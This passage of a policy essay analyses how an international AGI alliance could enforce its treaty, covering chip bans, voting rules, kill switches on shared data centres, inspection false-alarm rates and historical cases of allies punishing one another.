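Most designs rely on cutting off the supply of chips as a penalty. Belfield would let companies accumulate the chips for a frontier run only if they submit to oversight, and let countries import the newest chips only if they follow international safeguards. But a ban on new chips does not affect those already in use. Three months into a ban, a member whose stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year would still have 79% of the chips it would have had without the ban. After a year, it would have 38%. The ban would therefore hardly affect a project that was almost finished, though it would seriously hurt one with years to go.

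Withdrawing model access is much faster, as the American cut-off of June 2026 showed. It works best against a follower that uses the leader's models for its own research, but it is useless against a member that already has the weights or against the leader, which has its own models.

Trade restrictions have the opposite problem. Almost any large member could impose them, even on the United States, but a government expecting to win an AI race would probably accept a year of tariffs. Restrictions would also hurt the member imposing them. A European ban on American AI services, for example, would cut off European hospitals and companies that use them.

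Expelling a cheater may even help it, because it would no longer have to admit inspectors. MIRI's draft agreement for the United States and China avoids this by requiring a state that leaves to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own AI chip clusters. If the former member then raced for superintelligence, it would still be subject to "protective actions", which escalate from sanctions through cyberattacks to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but North Korea built the bomb despite the sanctions. Sabotaging an ally, such as Canada disabling a data centre in Texas, would be harder than sabotaging Iran, at least politically.

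Any member can publicise a violation without a vote, and Iklé considered world opinion's reaction as one possible consequence for the violator. Exposure works best when it leads the violating country's own courts or legislature to investigate. If a company has hidden the project from its government, that government can send in police and stop the work within hours, which no foreign penalty could do. Belfield proposes that regulators halt training runs that break the rules and possibly sanction the companies and data centres responsible. If the government itself ordered the project, exposure might only make it work faster, and could also alert China to how far along the project was.

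Iklé considers another response, in which the injured country takes the military measures it would have taken without an agreement. In an AI alliance, the honest members would resume their own frontier training. This would need no vote and punish nobody unfairly, but followers would have too few chips to catch up soon.

### Enforcing the Forethought draft against the United States

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States might be able to train a model above the limit without breaking the rules. A member may train such a model outside the project if the project approves. Approving an outside run is not among the decisions that the draft lists as needing two thirds of the votes, so a simple majority is enough. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could therefore approve its own run. It would still have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate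 AI research, but the draft does not name an overseer. The project can also change the limit as technology improves, apparently by simple majority, so the United States could raise it above whatever it wanted to train.

The limit may already be too high. IT之家 reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so a member could secretly train a similar model with a tenth of the compute the draft allows. That model would be very important to the alliance, but training it would not be a violation, even if inspectors found it. MIRI's agreement allows a faster response because a technical body can change the limits at once for 30 days unless the agreement's council objects.

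If the United States broke the rules, it could block any action against itself, because enforcement needs two thirds of the votes and it holds 52%. The draft also does not specify penalties for members. Forethought describes cutting off AI-related trade with non-members that are not in good standing, but the treaty has no clause on expelling a member. A country that lost its membership would lose the right to buy frontier chips through the project. That would hurt Canada much more than the United States, which designs most of the chips.

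The voting rule protects followers much less than it protects the United States. On the first day, before later buyers have any shares, the United States would have just over two thirds of the votes, enough to punish Canada by itself. Once all the shares had been sold to countries that vote, the United States and the seven founders other than Canada would together have about 65% of the votes, slightly less than the two thirds they would need. Forethought's main proposal also requires the agreement of six of the nine founders, which would protect Canada from the start. But this requirement would not make the United States easier to punish, because its critics would also need two thirds of the votes.

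One remedy is to stop the accused member from voting. Without the United States, the other shares would total 48 points and an enforcement decision would need 32. The other founders have only 15, so they would need support from later buyers and from countries in good standing, possibly including China. If only founders could vote, any six of the eight with average-sized shares would be enough.

The European Union has a similar rule. Its governments can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of the Union's basic values. The accused member has no vote on whether a breach exists, but all the others must agree that it does. In 2017, the European Commission began proceedings against Poland, and Hungary promised to veto any sanctions. The Commission ended the case in 2024 without imposing any. A two-thirds rule would prevent a single government from blocking sanctions, though Washington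 could find three supporters among the eight much more easily than Poland could have.

### Whether kill switches would fill the gap

Forethought's main answer to American defection is to give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centres. An ally could then act without winning a vote. The switches appear in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty, so they too would depend on a later agreement.

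A simple switch would send an "off" command, but the host could block it by unplugging a cable. A better design would make the chips depend on regular permission:

1. Each chip stops after 24 hours unless it receives a new permit.
2. Every day, each founder signs the permit with its own secret key.
3. The chip checks that all nine signatures are genuine and continues working.
4. If a founder refuses to sign, the chips stop when the last permit expires. Cutting the cable has the same effect.

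This switch would work well in the half of the data centres outside the United States, where the host could also cut the power. Inside the United States, the government would control the buildings and could send engineers to replace or bypass the part that checks the permits. American companies design most of the chips, so the engineers would know where to look. Allies might examine the design and seal the equipment against tampering, but a seal only shows that someone has broken in. The switch would probably only delay a seizure, though a delay of several months could still be very useful if the allies had a way to use the time.

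The larger problem is that the switches cover only the project's own chips. They are meant for a case where the United States takes over the joint data centres after AGI exists. A hidden project would run elsewhere, on chips belonging to the armed forces or a private company, so stopping the joint project would punish every member except the one that cheated. Even in a takeover, the United States could copy the weights before the chips stopped and run them on private hardware, of which it has more than the rest of the world combined.

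Forethought suspects that the United States would not accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the eight smaller founders owned half the chips in equal parts, each could remove about 6% of the project's compute. No founder could halt the project alone, which should make the plan easier for the United States to accept. But even if all eight destroyed their chips, the United States could continue with the other half.

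### Misuse and false alarms

A switch that any of nine governments can use is dangerous even if nobody cheats. A prime minister might threaten to use it in a dispute over tariffs. China could try to steal one country's key. A follower with its own hidden project would have an especially good reason to claim that someone else was cheating, since stopping the joint project would give it time to catch up.

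Suppose each of the nine founders has a 1% chance per year of wrongly stopping the project, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^9, or about 9%. If three founders had to act together, the chance would be less than 0.01%. But the United States could then prevent a shutdown by persuading six of the eight allies not to take part, which might be feasible if most of them depended on American AI and troops.

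Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If each visit to an honest member had a 1% chance of producing one, monthly visits to nine honest members (108 a year) would have about a 66% chance of producing at least one a year. Most alarms might be false. If one visit in 50 were to a member with a hidden project, and inspectors detected it a fifth of the time, 10,000 visits would produce 40 genuine alarms from the 200 visits to violators and 98 false ones from the other 9,800. An alarm would then have only a 29% chance of being right.

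A government that destroyed its chips after every alarm would therefore usually be acting on a false one. A quick second inspection would be a much better response. MIRI proposes inspections within 24 hours when there is a credible concern. If a second, more thorough inspection found 60% of real projects and had the same 1% false alarm rate, it would confirm 24 of the 40 genuine cases and only about one of the 98 false ones. An alarm confirmed by the second check would have about a 96% chance of being right, and the allies would have lost a day or two instead of a month.

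During those days, members could pause the joint data centres and require the accused member to leave its chips and records unchanged. A pause is easy to reverse if the alarm is false, but it could disrupt any hospitals and companies that depend on the same chips, so the alliance would have to separate everyday services from research before an emergency. It would also have to decide in advance what happens if the accused refuses the second inspection. Treating a refusal as proof of a violation would be unfair to a member protecting military secrets, but ignoring it would make the inspection pointless.

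### How allies have punished one another

The United States has stopped allies from developing nuclear weapons, usually in private and by threatening things they could not easily replace.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. It arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. The American embassy in Seoul had recognised the programme by the end of 1974. The United States threatened to block finance for a power reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk, while Canada delayed the sale of another reactor. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976, a little over a year after the embassy recognised the programme. But the pressure did not end all secret work. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched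 a little uranium in 2000. Inspectors would struggle to find small AI research projects, which are comparable to these experiments.

The United States had to pressure Taiwan more than once. In 1976 Taiwan promised the United States not to separate plutonium, and the following year Washington made it dismantle some of its facilities. Work resumed in the 1980s. The CIA knew about it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then confronted Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui. By March, Taiwan had stopped the work and agreed to close its largest research reactor. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and few other countries supported it.

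The United States acted quickly against Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in 1988 because it had an informant inside and did not have to persuade anyone else. It was also lucky that nuclear programmes take years. A two-month response would have been early enough to stop Taiwan from building a bomb, but it might be too late for an AI project that takes three months.

The penalties for a leak to an outsider came much more slowly. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a weapons company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controls. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which Western allies and Japan limited exports to communist countries, and the companies disguised them with false export papers.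 CoCom had no inspectors and left enforcement to each member government.

In December 1985, a man who had worked on the deal for a trading company wrote to CoCom. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it and accepted its denial. The affair became public in 1987, after the United States had gathered more evidence. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all of Toshiba's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and both Japan and Norway tightened their export laws.

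American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts lobbied against a full ban, and the law that Congress passed in August 1988 was much weaker. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies, with exceptions. By then, the machines had been in the Soviet Union for at least four years, and nobody could get them back. Stolen model weights would be just as hard to recover, and they would lose much of their value in four years.

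The scandal did improve enforcement, because it embarrassed two governments into taking export controls more seriously. It also suggests that allies find it easier to punish a company than a government. An AI alliance could therefore write penalties for companies into each member's law, so that a leak would lead to a trial instead of a diplomatic crisis.

### Patrons and clients

In all of these cases, the United States applied the pressure. It can do so very fast. In November 1956, Britain accepted a ceasefire within two days of landing troops at Suez, partly because Washington refused to help it defend the pound. Allies have rarely had such leverage over the United States.

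Turkey came closest. It invaded Cyprus in 1974 with American weapons, and in February 1975 Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey because it had broken the terms on which it received those weapons. That July, Turkey suspended American operations at bases on its territory, including stations that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo in October and lifted it in 1978, though Turkish troops were still in Cyprus. Turkey had leverage because it hosted something the United States badly needed and could not quickly build elsewhere, but getting the embargo lifted still took three years.

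Suppose the United States could impose a penalty worth half the prize on a follower caught cheating, while the followers together could impose a penalty worth only 5% of the prize on the United States. If monthly inspections each had a 20% chance of catching a hidden project, then by the arithmetic earlier in this section, the larger penalty would deter any project that took at least five months, but the smaller one would deter only those that took at least 14. The United States would also probably finish a hidden project sooner than a follower would, because it has the best models and the most chips. An alliance that wanted equal protection would therefore have to inspect the United States much more thoroughly than anyone else.

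Forethought lists other threats that allies could use to bring the United States into the project, and the same threats could help hold it to the agreement. Allies could ban their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets to AI products, attack American data centres or go to war. But these allies would rely on American protection, and a threat of war by the Netherlands would not be credible. Stopping work by Dutch and South Korean suppliers is more realistic. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and two of the three companies that dominate the market for the specialised memory in AI chips are South Korean. Stopping both countries' suppliers would hurt American chipmaking within months, but existing chips would keep working, and the two countries would lose some of their most valuable exports.

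Allies could make this threat more credible by arranging the punishment in advance, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Russia or China could have vetoed new UN sanctions, so the negotiators arranged for the old ones to return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

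An AI alliance could reverse its own voting rule in the same way. The supply of lithography machines and memory, the work permits of allied researchers, and the power for data centres on allied soil could require renewal every 30 days. If three founders objected, the renewal would fail even with 52% of the votes in favour. The United States might refuse to sign such a treaty, but the allies would not need its consent, because they control everything on the list. They would have to pass the necessary laws while AGI was still some way off. They would also have to agree on how to compensate the Netherlands and South Korea, which would otherwise bear most of the cost.
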